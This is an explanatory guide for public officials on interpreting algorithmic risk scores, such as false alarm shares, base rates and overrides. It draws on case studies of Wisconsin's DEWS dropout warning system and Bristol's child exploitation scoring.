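# How frontline public officials should check, interpret and act on algorithmic risk scores about individuals

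## What a risk score says about a person

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded data, that estimates how likely a stated outcome is for one person or family. Public agencies use these scores to identify pupils who may drop out of school, children who may come to harm, benefit claims that may be fraudulent and jobseekers who may stay out of work for a long time. The scores often go to frontline officials, the public employees who deal with the person directly or decide the case, such as teachers, caseworkers, benefits clerks and police officers.

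A caseworker opens a file and finds a risk score of 8, or a red label, beside a family's name. She also has other evidence, perhaps notes from earlier visits and a phone call that morning. How she should use the score depends on where it came from, how often similar scores are wrong, and what happens to the family once she acts.

### From records to a label

Developers build a risk tool from old cases. They might take every family reported to an agency over several years, along with what the agency had on file at the time, such as ages, earlier reports, missed school days and benefit history. They then choose an outcome that the records also show, such as whether a child went to hospital with an injury within two years. A statistical model, which can be anything from a short weighted checklist to a machine-learning program, estimates which combinations of entries went with that outcome more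 often. For a new family, the model returns roughly the rate at which the outcome occurred among old cases with similar entries.

To sort people by that estimate, the agency needs a threshold, the score above which it puts a person in a category such as "high risk". Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write the rule as R(X) > t, where X is the recorded facts about a person, R(X) is the estimated probability of the outcome given those facts, and t is the threshold. The threshold may depend on the agency's budget or on a judgement about which kind of mistake is worse. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing such systems, describe a common practice in which the agency ranks everyone by score and acts on the top k, where k is the number of cases its staff can handle. Hiring another caseworker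 then turns some amber families red, although nothing about the families has changed. Two children whose scores differ by one point can get different colours, and the colours alone do not show how small the difference is.

### Similar people in the past

A risk score describes how often an outcome occurred in a group of similar people. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 on the state's dropout tool means that pupils with very similar data graduated on schedule 60% of the time in earlier years. The tool is well calibrated if about 60% of the pupils who score 60 do graduate on time, and the other scores are equally accurate. Officials should want a well-calibrated tool, but calibration alone does not make a tool useful. A tool that gave every pupil the state's average graduation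 rate would be well calibrated but could not tell one pupil from another.

The harder problem is deciding what "similar" means. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the example of forecasting Alice's chance of dying within the next year. The forecaster can pick a group that Alice belongs to and report the share of its members who died. But Alice belongs to many groups, and her age group, her weight group and the two combined may all have different death rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid predictive methods in medicine can give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors. Two sound tools could disagree in the same way about a child. What later happens to that child would not show which tool was right,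 because the harm either occurs or does not, and data can only check averages over large groups.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) searched the main interpretations of probability for one that would give a single person a risk of their own. He ended up with values that hold only relative to a specified body of information. This seems the most useful way for an official to think about a risk score, which is an estimate given the entries in the database. If a caseworker learned yesterday that a violent partner has moved out of the home, and the entries do not include this, the score does not account for it.

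### A thousand children

Suppose an agency uses a tool to score 1,000 children, of whom 20 will suffer serious harm in the next two years. The base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole group scored, is therefore 2%. The tool flags 14 of the 20 children who will be harmed and 98 of the 980 who won't, so 98 of its 112 flags are wrong.

That makes 112 flagged children, and the flag is right for 14 of them, or 12.5%. The false alarm share is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome does not occur, here 98 of 112, or 87.5%. (Saleiro and colleagues, like most of the technical literature, call it the false discovery rate.) The false positive rate divides the same 98 children by everyone for whom the outcome does not occur, here 980, which gives 10%. A caseworker looking at a flagged file needs the false alarm share. If she hears "a false positive rate of 10%" instead, she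 may conclude that nine flags in ten are right, when almost nine in ten are wrong.

The tool also leaves 888 children unflagged, and six of them suffer the harm. Each of the six is a miss, the term for an unflagged person for whom the outcome occurs.

Suppose the same tool is used on a group with a base rate of 20%, and it still flags 70% of the children who will suffer harm and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

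| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Children who will suffer the harm | 20 | 200 |
| Flagged among them | 14 | 140 |
| Flagged among the others | 98 of 980 | 80 of 800 |
| All flagged children | 112 | 220 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12.5% | 63.6% |
| False alarm share | 87.5% | 36.4% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Misses among the unflagged | 6 of 888 | 60 of 780 |

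The false positive rate is the same as before, but most flags are now correct. Not being flagged is less reassuring, because about one in 13 unflagged children comes to harm, compared with one in 148 before. An agency that uses a tool built for families already under investigation on all families in a city should expect the opposite change.

In *A simpler way to understand the results of risk assessment instruments*, Munro (2004) did this calculation for child protection, using the published error rates of a real instrument that flagged 69% of abusive families and correctly cleared 74% of the others. Among families already referred to an agency, where she assumed a base rate of 40%, 276 of 432 flags would be right, or about 64%. In the general population, where she assumed a base rate of 0.4%, only 3 of 262 would be right, or about 1%. Both base rates were her own educated estimates, so the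 difference between the two results matters more than the exact figures.

People are bad at working out how many positive results are true when they get the figures as percentages. In an example from Munro, 20% of families are abusive, and a test catches 90% of them and clears 80% of the rest, so 53% of its positive results are true. In research on doctors, the vast majority answered questions of this type with a figure between 70% and 90%. They did much better when they got the figures as whole numbers of people, which is a good reason for an agency to give its staff counts.

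A single accuracy figure is no substitute. At the lower base rate, the invented tool classifies 896 of the 1,000 children correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but a tool that flagged nobody would classify 980 correctly.

High false alarm shares occur in practice. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, puts the share at 89–91% for one tool's flag for new violent crime, counting as a false alarm every flagged person whom the police did not rearrest on a violent charge within six months. A score does give some information about an individual, although the guide claims that it gives none about how a specific individual will behave. In the invented example, a flagged child is about six times as likely to come to harm as the average child in the group (12.5% against 2%). Harm to that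 child is still unlikely, but an official with nothing else to go on would be right to look at the case sooner.

Errors are harder to count once a tool is in use. If a caseworker visits a flagged family and prevents the harm, the records show a flag and no harm, just as they would for a false alarm. Some of the 98 could be cases in which her visit prevented harm. The same problem affects the old cases developers use to build a model, because the outcomes in those records already reflect whatever earlier officials did.

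### Following a score and departing from it

Munro advises treating a result as a hypothesis and continuing to test it, because people who have formed a judgement about a family tend to notice what fits it and are slow to see what does not. A caseworker who trusts a red label too much will go on to find support for it, and one who trusts a green label too much will overlook warning signs.

*Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), which Thea Snow of the innovation foundation Nesta wrote for the UK government's Supporting Families blog, illustrates the options with an invented social worker, Molly, who answers calls about children's welfare. One call concerns a child who has missed a week of school. The tool rates the child low risk, but Molly telephones the mother, finds her wildly erratic and escalates the case. This is an override, an official's decision to depart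 from the action recommended for a score or its category. It is well founded because Molly has evidence that was not used to calculate the score.

In another call, a neighbour reports shouting and slammed doors. The score is low again and Molly again overrides it, this time because she heard that morning about a child who died after similar reports. She has learned nothing new about this family. An agency that only counts how often its staff depart from the score cannot tell this override from the earlier one.

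Molly can also defer to the tool when she should not. A caller describes a child who has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks, the tool rates the child low risk, and Molly closes the case despite her misgivings. Snow calls this automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output despite evidence that should cast doubt on it. A related fault is selective adherence, the tendency to follow the output more readily when it agrees with what one already believes about a group. For example, a clerk who thinks that migrants cheat may accept fraud flags on migrants but double-check flags on everyone else. He adds his own prejudice to any errors the tool already makes, though he may feel that he is using it critically.

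### What the tool predicts and what would help

Developers can only build a model to predict outcomes that somebody recorded, and records often leave out what officials care about. Developers then use a proxy, a recorded outcome that the model predicts instead. Liu and colleagues give the example of health programmes that offer extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need. Widely used tools for choosing these patients predict future healthcare costs, because costs are in the billing records. But a very ill patient who seldom gets to a doctor costs little, so they can receive a low score. In child welfare, the tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will be removed from home, as a proxy for abuse. Officials need to know the proxy to understand what a high score means.

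An official with an accurate score for the right outcome may still not know what to do. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs only a forecast of rain because the umbrella's effect is already known. They contrast this with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug, who needs to know whether the patient will do better with it than without it. A forecast of how ill the patient will become does not answer that question. Most decisions in schools and social services seem closer to the doctor's.

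*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) quotes an education researcher as saying, "You don't improve things by predicting them better," and the paper's simple model shows why. Suppose a student stays in college only if she has both the academic grounding and the time to study, and that each is missing in a quarter of students, independently of the other. Of 16 students, nine will then stay, three lack only the grounding, three lack only the time because they work too many hours, and one lacks both. A perfect predictor of dropout would identify all seven students at risk. If the college tutors all seven, it keeps only the three who lacked just the grounding. The three short of time needed money, and the last student needed both tutoring and money. If somebody instead asks each of the seven what is making it hard to stay, the college can keep six of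 them with one measure each. The model is deliberately simple and real obstacles are messier, but its predictor is better than any real tool could be.

One American scheme scored people who claimed unemployment insurance by how long they would probably stay on benefits, and sent those with high scores to employment and training services. Researchers found that the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

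Risk can still be a reasonable basis for deciding who gets help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping those at highest risk tends to do more good than choosing people at random. Choosing people by how much they would gain could do better still, but agencies often lack the data to estimate that gain reliably. Some would also defend helping the worst-off first, even where others would gain more. An agency that holds this moral position should say so.

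### Help, a queue or an investigation

Agencies use scores to offer help, to decide whom to see first, and to choose whom to investigate or sanction. The 98 false alarms and six misses in the invented example would harm different people in different ways, depending on the use.

If a flag leads to an offer of help, a family that does not need it can decline. The family loses a few minutes and may feel insulted, and the agency loses some money. The serious harm is to the six children whose families never get the offer. Saleiro and colleagues therefore advise agencies to worry most about missed cases when the response is mainly assistive. How far this advice holds depends on the kind of help. In *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, a 2020 paper, the harm of a mistaken offer depends on how welcome and how restrictive the support is.

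In a queue everyone is seen eventually, but errors delay some visits. If staff visit ten families a day and begin with the 112 flagged ones, none of the six missed children gets a visit before the twelfth day. Each false alarm near the front also delays everyone behind it, including children among the 14 whom the tool flagged correctly. A two-week delay hardly matters for a pupil who may drop out in two years, but it can be far too long for a child in danger at home.

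When a flag leads to an investigation or a sanction, false alarms become the main worry. Investigators question 98 families, or a benefits office stops their payments, over something that was not going to happen, and the families cannot refuse. Missed cases still have victims if the outcome is harm to a child. If the outcome is benefit fraud, the government loses money, which it can absorb more easily than a household can manage a month without income.

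An official cannot always tell from a programme's name which use of a score it involves. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues describes supervised release, under which American courts let some defendants go home before trial on conditions, using risk scores to help decide which ones. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release consists of electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, provided counsellors and social services. The unemployment scheme was similarly ambiguous because its services were compulsory, and a claimant who was wrongly flagged had to attend a course she did not need.

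## Wisconsin schools: dropout scores with little instruction

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction used a tool called the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to score the state's middle school pupils by how likely they were to finish high school on time. About nine in ten Wisconsin pupils graduate within the usual four years, but the rate varies widely by race and ethnicity. In 2022 it was 94% for White pupils, 82% for Hispanic pupils and 71% for Black pupils, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a summary by The Markup, a technology news site, of its long investigation.

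In 2011, the year before it began piloting DEWS, the department asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker dropped the grants and cut state funding for schools by nearly $800 million. Schools could use DEWS at almost no cost to find the pupils who needed help, but they had to pay for the help themselves.

### From school records to a colour

DEWS used more than 40 facts about each pupil and the pupil's school. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) obtained the data and models from the department and list all of these facts in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Some are what a teacher would expect, such as attendance, suspensions, changes of school and results in the state reading and maths exams. Others are race, gender, disability status, command of English and eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches, which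 depends on family income. The rest describe the pupil's year group, including its average test scores and the percentage who are not White.

Each year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. For eighth graders in 2020–21, it used data on pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The model estimated each current pupil's chance of graduating on time, on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher score therefore meant a lower risk, although the label beside it stated a level of risk. The system's name mentions only dropout, but according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* page, DEWS predicted either dropping out or taking more than four years to graduate, so a pupil who earned a diploma in the fifth year counted the same as one who never earned it.

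The department then put a margin of error of about 3 points either way, for nearly every pupil, around the score and compared the resulting range with a threshold of 78.5. A pupil who scored 74 had a range of 71 to 77, all below the threshold, and got a red label for high risk. A pupil who scored 77 had a range of 74 to 80, which included the threshold, and got a yellow label for moderate risk. A pupil who scored 83 got a green label. About 11% of pupils got a red label each year and 6% a yellow one. The department had picked 78.5 early on to put a suitable number of pupils in each category, and schools could use a different threshold.

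A pupil could therefore be labeled "high risk" even with an estimated 75% chance of graduating on time. The red label was easy to misread as a forecast that the pupil would drop out.

The scores could also be out of date. Wisconsin cancelled its exams in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, so the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction calculated eighth graders' 2020–21 scores from tests they had taken in sixth grade. Some pupils had no score because the department had too little data on them. It warned schools that a missing score did not mean a pupil was safe, and asked them to find out why it was missing.

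### What staff could see

School staff logged on to a state website and saw a list of their pupils, each with a colour, a score and a margin of error. They also saw separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. All but the test rating followed simple rules. More than 20 days' absence in the previous year was rated high risk, as was more than one change of school or a suspension of three days or more. A counsellor could act on these ratings, for example by asking a pupil who had missed 25 days about the absences.

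Staff did not see how race, family income or disability had affected a pupil's score. According to The Markup, the department's guide to using DEWS never mentioned that race, gender and lunch status were important inputs. Another department web page said that "a combination of student demographic attributes" helped to compare pupils with the most similar group, but it did not name the attributes. Two pupils with the same attendance, test results and disciplinary record could get different scores, and their counsellor would have had no way to find out why.

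Staff in the Cudahy district told reporters that they had not heard of the dropout predictions but that their counsellors were excited about the resource. After reading the reporters' findings, the district's superintendent replied, "That certainly changes my perspective!!" Mia Townsend, a former Milwaukee pupil who appears in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), was taken aback that an algorithm would use race to predict pupils' futures. She thought the state should use the information to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling the children in them.

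A department spokesperson defended the system, saying that its mathematics reflected a racist education system and that the department needed such tools to make education fairer. The defence has some merit, because leaving race out of a model does not remove the inequalities in the school records. This is a reason for the department to measure racial gaps, but it does not explain why a counsellor should use a score without knowing that race is part of it.

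### Guidance without a procedure

The state's written guidance sensibly described DEWS as a starting point for inquiry and encouraged schools to combine the score with newer local information. A fact sheet from the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction compared the score to a car's "check engine" light, a sign that somebody should take a closer look. The department's guide for schools was less cautious. Perdomo and colleagues report that it recommended immediate action on pupils with red labels and told schools to look at yellow ones only afterwards. Neither the advice to inquire nor the advice to act was compulsory, and a busy counsellor could easily act on a red label without inquiring first.

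Several administrators said they had received little training in how the predictions worked. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" Sara Croney, the superintendent of the Maple district, told The Markup. The department ran training sessions around the state and published guides and videos, but these evidently did not reach many of the people who needed them.

The department had known about part of this problem for years. It had worked with REL Midwest, a federally funded research centre, to study how middle school principals saw and used DEWS, but the study stayed unpublished. In *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, Clune and Knowles (2016) reported its main theme, that the link between the scores and any help for pupils was weaker than it could be. Jared Knowles, who had designed DEWS, and Clune concluded that schools clearly needed more guidance,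 tools and training. The study came out only after the reporter Todd Feathers requested it under the state's open records law (*WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study*, 2023).

Clune and Knowles also explain that the state had little influence over how schools used the lists it sent to principals, because it offered no money or rewards for using them well and could not punish anyone for ignoring them. They recommended that schools volunteer for a fuller procedure that already existed nationally, in which a school sets up a team and gives it time to meet. The team reviews the data, asks teachers and parents for new information, and then matches each pupil to a suitable kind of help. It follows the pupil's progress and changes the help if it isn't working. Once a year, it checks whether the warning signs and thresholds still pick out the right pupils.

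Schools could also add or remove names under this procedure. That would have been useful in Wisconsin, where schools' own lists of at-risk pupils included some whom DEWS had not flagged and left out others whom it had. Such a disagreement is a good reason to look at a pupil again, whichever list turns out to be right.

### What schools did with the labels

It is unclear how many schools used DEWS. In an informal survey by The Markup, 38% of the 80 districts that responded said they used it. Perdomo and colleagues examined state records for 2018 to 2021 and found that about two thirds of districts logged on at least once a year. One login was enough to download every score in the district, so a login shows only that someone opened the system. Larger and poorer districts logged on more. Small rural districts had less need for the scores because their teachers knew the children.

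High school counsellors were the main users, and they relied on the labels to sort new ninth graders before or soon after they arrived. Some schools made summer home visits to pupils with a high-risk label, wrote to their parents or gave them mentors. Families could decline most of this. But in Racine, middle schools once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. The model did not predict violence. A pupil could have a red label because of low test scores and several changes of school, and being sent to a separate classroom would not help with either problem.

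Even an offer of help can stigmatise a pupil. Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee and then in a mostly White suburb, believed her schools had probably considered her high risk. She credited her success to people who gave her a second chance, and worried that other children would not get one if they were labelled. Interviews with a few former pupils cannot show how common such harm was, but they give a reason to share a pupil's risk colour only with staff who need it, and to begin a conversation with the pupil by asking about the missed days.

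### How often the labels were right

In the department's 2021 validation, 97% of the pupils DEWS predicted would graduate on time did so. Of those it predicted would not, 74% also graduated on time, which is almost three false alarms for each pupil correctly identified.

Knowles, who designed the system, had been prepared to accept far more false alarms. *Of Needles and Haystacks* (2015), Knowles's paper on the system, states a tolerance of 25 false alarms for each dropout found. At that ratio, 96% of flags would be wrong. This is defensible if a flag leads to a phone call and a missed dropout means a young person goes without a diploma. It is much harder to defend if a flag leads to something like the separate classroom in Racine. Setting the tolerance required a judgement about what schools would do with a flag, but the state let schools decide how to respond.

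Perdomo and colleagues got similar results from about 215,000 pupils whom DEWS had scored in eighth grade. The table applies these pupils' graduation rates, and the usual share of pupils with each colour, to an imagined 1,000 pupils.

| Label | Pupils per 1,000 | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (high risk) | 110 | just under 70% | 33 |
| Yellow (moderate risk) | 60 | 83% | 10 |
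| Green (low risk) | 830 | nearly 97% | 25 |

Pupils with a red label were about ten times as likely to miss on-time graduation as pupils with a green one, so the label was informative. But the green group was so large that more than a third of those who did not graduate on time came from it, and a counsellor who opened only the red files would have overlooked them.

Some other systems have a lower share of false alarms. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) cites a review of several early warning systems in which between a fifth and a third of flagged pupils graduated without further help. Wisconsin's share is higher partly because its graduation rate is high and partly because its threshold is generous.

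Perdomo and colleagues also found that the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating on time, across the scale. They call this error benign because pupils with higher scores still graduated more often, and schools mainly used DEWS to decide whom to see first. It was less benign for a teacher who read the score as the state had defined it, or for a pupil who learned their score.

### The racial gaps

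The Markup reported that DEWS's predictions that pupils would not graduate on time were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. It also reported that the department had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were more accurate for non-White pupils. These findings may appear to conflict because they describe different errors.

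Among pupils who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating, DEWS gave White pupils a score of around 35 and other pupils a score closer to 60. Both scores are too low, but the second is closer to the true chance, which is what the researchers meant by accuracy. A school working up its list from the lowest score would therefore reach the White pupils first, although the others needed help just as much. Both groups would have red labels, so staff could not see the problem from the colours.

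The reported finding of more false alarms for Black pupils is consistent with this if the state counted errors among the pupils who graduated (the false positive rate). Black pupils in Wisconsin graduate less often, so DEWS flagged more of them, including more of those who went on to graduate. If so, Black pupils were more likely to wrongly get a red label, and those who needed help were likely to wait behind White pupils with the same need. A school that ignored some red labels on Black pupils to correct for the false alarms would worsen the delays for those who needed help.

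### Whether a red label helped

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels affected graduation by comparing pupils just on either side of the threshold, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. A pupil whose range has a top of 78.4 is practically the same as one whose range has a top of 78.6, but the first has a red label and the second a yellow one, and the state told schools to attend to red first. If a red label led to help that worked, the graduation rate should jump at the threshold.

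The researchers studied the 1,888 pupils whose range ended within one point of the threshold, in districts that had logged on. They checked that pupils on the two sides were alike in attendance, race, family income and other respects, and that scores did not bunch on one side. They fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

A red label instead of a yellow one is estimated to have raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval -2 to 12). A yellow label instead of a green one is estimated to have raised it by about 2 points (interval about -3 to 7). A 5-point increase would be large, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one. When the researchers included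 pupils within two points of the threshold, the estimate fell to 2.4 points, and its interval again included zero.

Press coverage was more negative. In April 2023 The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, reported that DEWS "has had no effect on graduation rates" for pupils with high-risk labels. The September 2023 version of the paper could not reliably rule out zero effect, but it says the system may have raised graduation rates. Failing to rule out zero does not show that the effect is zero, especially when the interval extends to 12 points. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, was more careful, writing for the same outlet in September that the label "may not have helped students at all".

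The comparison also covers only pupils with scores of about 75, so it cannot show what happened to a pupil who scored 30. It measures the effect of the colour, not of the whole system. If counsellors relied on scores and absences rather than colours, they would have treated nearly identical pupils alike, and graduation rates would be the same for both colours even if DEWS had helped counsellors to help both groups. The more likely reason for a weak effect is the one Clune and Knowles gave in 2016, that many schools had no good way of using a label to help pupils, but the graduation data cannot show whether they were right.

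### Targeting schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also examined whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything in the DEWS records, plus some census and school finance data, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils who were not in the training data. For each model, they looked at the 11% of pupils with the lowest predicted chances of graduating, the same share that DEWS labelled red.

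Of the pupils chosen with the full model, 61% had graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen from school and district facts alone. The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help adds 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating, either list would yield the same number of extra graduates, because both groups' chances were well below 95% and left room for the full gain.

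Targeting schools works because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the pupils who leave without a diploma. Within a single school, individual facts such as race and test scores did little to improve predictions of who would graduate. A list of schools is also cheaper to make and easier to explain to parents, and the state can respond with smaller classes or better buildings, which a counsellor can't provide for one pupil.

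The argument depends heavily on assuming that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by the same 5 percentage points. In a test group of 40,000, each list would contain about 4,400 pupils, so under that assumption either list would yield about 220 extra graduates. But the individual list would include roughly 1,700 pupils who did not graduate on time, compared with roughly 1,400 on the school-based list. If help enabled one in eight of these pupils to graduate, the individual list would yield about 215 extra graduates and the school-based list about 175. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The school-based list might even do better, since its pupils had higher attendance and test scores and may have needed less help to graduate.

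The researchers point to a bigger drawback, which is that every pupil in a district gets the same score, so a struggling pupil in a successful district is overlooked. About 10% of the test group were not flagged by the school-based model even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The researchers expect that counsellors in better-resourced schools would have time for these pupils, which is plausible but untested. They also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

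Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave García Mathewson another reason to favour the idea: aggregate data, where it serves the purpose, can protect pupils' privacy and civil rights while keeping the system fair. Pupils would not be labelled individually based on their own race, but race would still be part of the calculation, because the researchers' school-level data included the percentage of non-White pupils in a year group and the racial make-up of the district.

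A state can use both approaches at different levels. It can send money to the five schools based on school-level figures, while a counsellor in a prosperous suburb uses an attendance register, and perhaps nothing else, to spot pupils who have stopped turning up.

### Trials in other states

Early warning systems spread widely before anyone had good evidence that they worked. By 2014–15, 52% of respondents to a federal survey said they had one. Perdomo and colleagues summarise two randomised trials that came later. In the first, published in 2017, Faria and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with some 38,000 pupils, to adopt an early warning system. The system was the same team-based procedure that Clune and Knowles had recommended for Wisconsin. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent in those schools than in the others. The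 system had no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and the share of pupils with low grades, and schools found it hard to put into practice. Mac Iver and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2019 after a two-year trial in 41 schools.

These trials were too short to show much about graduation, and a procedure that schools only partly adopted had little chance of working. They still give reason to doubt that training alone would have made DEWS effective. The schools in the first trial had a proper procedure to follow, and it improved attendance only slightly in the first year.

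The newest evidence is more hopeful but weaker, because it comes from schools that chose how much to use a system. Clausen and colleagues studied a system that Montana piloted in 2012 and offered to all its districts from 2015. It uses attendance, behaviour, grades and changes of school, but not race, family income or disability. It estimates each pupil's probability of dropping out, and flags pupils as at risk from 15% and at extreme risk from 35%. Schools that joined the pilot worked one to one with a state data coach.

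Graduation improved in schools that used the system intensively, compared with schools that did not adopt it. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between schools and for statewide trends, but they could not rule out that the schools which uploaded data most often were also changing in other ways. Their interviews give a reason to suspect this, because use of the system depended on the principal. Where the principal was keen, the data reached teachers and counsellors, who put a lot of effort into building relationships with pupils. A principal who cares that much about dropout may well raise graduation even without risk scores.

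In the researchers' survey, 39% of participating schools used no data when they intervened with pupils. Only 23% of the people invited responded, so the figure leaves out those who ignored both the system and the survey. Montana had removed the inputs that caused most of the anger in Wisconsin, but in some of its schools, too, scores led to no action.

### After the dashboards closed

On 12 October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the DEWS dashboards, along with those of a related system that predicted readiness for college and work. Less than three weeks earlier, a spokesperson had told García Mathewson that the department had been hearing concerns for some time and was considering changes. In its notice, the department gave no reason for the withdrawal. It said it was evaluating the future of the systems and that districts should keep using local data to prevent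 dropouts.

The same notice was still up in August 2026, with no replacement named, so schools have gone back to their own records. They can still apply most of the simple rules from the old dashboards. A counsellor can count the pupils who missed more than 20 days last year, or changed school twice, without a statewide model. But she no longer has a second list to compare with her own, which might have shown her a pupil whom nobody at the school was worried about.

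## Bristol: child exploitation scores for council staff and schools

From 2016 to 2023, social workers and police in Bristol, a city in south-west England, used algorithmic scores to look for children who might be victims of sexual or criminal exploitation. The scores came from the Think Family Database, which Bristol City Council created with Avon and Somerset Police and still runs. A high score could put a child's name on a list for the police, whereas a red label in Wisconsin usually led to a letter or a mentor, if it led to anything.

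### Records from seven suppliers

From 2015 Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who ran the council's support for children and families, headed Insight Bristol, a small joint team that brought together records from bodies such as schools and the police. He explained the reason to Wilding and Burgess for *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, published by the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine WIRED in June 2026. A school might know that a child was missing more and more lessons, while the police might know that the same child had just witnessed domestic abuse for the first time. Neither fact alone would necessarily bring in social services, but somebody who saw both might realise that the family was in trouble.

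The records come from the council's own departments, the police, the national education and welfare ministries, two health bodies and the children's charity Barnardo's. They cover many subjects, including school attendance, benefits, rent arrears, mental health, drug treatment and domestic abuse. According to Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* page, they concern about 55,000 families. *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, an account of the same investigation by the local newsroom the Bristol Cable, gives a figure of around 475,000 current and former residents. That would be almost nine people per family, so the figure presumably includes many people outside the 55,000 families.

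The team did not ask residents for consent. It relied on "legal gateways", laws that let agencies share data they need for duties such as protecting children. Davies argued that asking would have falsely implied that residents had a choice, because the agencies had to keep the records anyway. Residents could not opt out at first, but the council later offered an opt-out in its tax letters. Government reviewers from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation were unconvinced in 2021, writing that "legality is not the same as legitimacy".

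### What each score measured

Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling*, an undated explanation for residents, describes three scores. One estimates which pupils will end up "NEET" (not in education, employment or training).

| Score | How the council says the team made it | Who received it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation | Known risk factors in police records, combined with a predictive model | Council safeguarding staff, police exploitation team | Shut down in May 2023 |
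| Criminal exploitation | Known risk factors in police records, added up | Council safeguarding staff, police | Shut down in May 2023 |
| NEET | Predictive model built on young people who had been NEET for six months or more | Council safeguarding, post-16 and participation staff; some school staff | In use |

The council says it used no predictive model for criminal exploitation because it had no clearly defined group of exploited children to train one on. But according to the 2026 reporting, the score also drew on housing support, rent arrears and free school meals. Slides by Davies (2020) list both the police and the council as data sources for the score, which fits the reporting better. The team may also have changed the method between documents.

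The sexual exploitation score is better documented, because Insight Bristol (2019) described it in an application for a policing award. The team began work after an official review of Operation Brooke criticised agencies for reacting to abuse rather than looking for it. Operation Brooke was a police investigation into the sexual exploitation of children in Bristol, and courts later sentenced thirteen offenders to a combined 116 years in prison.

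The team needed past cases to build a model, but few exploited children appear in successful prosecutions. Instead, it used children whom specialists had assessed and given a Barnardo's exploitation worker, about 1,000 of them according to the reporters. Having a worker was a proxy for being exploited, so the model learned only from exploitation that professionals had already recognised, and its examples left out exploited children whom nobody had referred. The team used each child's records as they stood on the day the worker started, because the worker's help would later lower the risk.

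The model then scored other children by how closely they matched those records, using more than ninety facts about each child and their family. A checklist of risk factors from police analysts produced a second score, and each child received the higher of the two. The team also counted the risky people in a child's social circle, treating two people as connected if at least three recorded events, such as a crime or a missing person report, involved them both. The same method picked out adults. The team warned that an adult with many risky connections might be a witness or a potential victim, and it labelled the list "Subjects Over 18" instead of "offenders".

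Scores ran from 1 to 100. IICSA's *Child sexual exploitation by organised networks investigation report* includes evidence from a Bristol representative, who told the national inquiry into child sexual abuse that the model was "mirroring". It showed that a child had the same characteristics as someone who had been exploited, but did not predict that the child would be. A score of 80 did not mean that 80% of similar children were exploited. Resemblance scores can rank children, but unless they come with a rate, as Wisconsin's scores did despite their faults, a caseworker cannot tell whether most children who score 80 are in danger or hardly any.

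### Tests that could not count false alarms

The award application reports that, in testing, the model identified 94% of the Barnardo's children, and that these children made up 69% of all the people it identified. The team concluded that the model was technically sound.

The model had been trained on data about these children, so finding them again was an easy test. The application counts the other 31% as people whose risk had previously gone unnoticed. Some may have been at risk, and the purpose of the project was to find such children. But every false alarm would also be in that 31%, and the test could not distinguish false alarms from children really at risk. Someone would have had to investigate those cases or follow the children for a year or two to find out.

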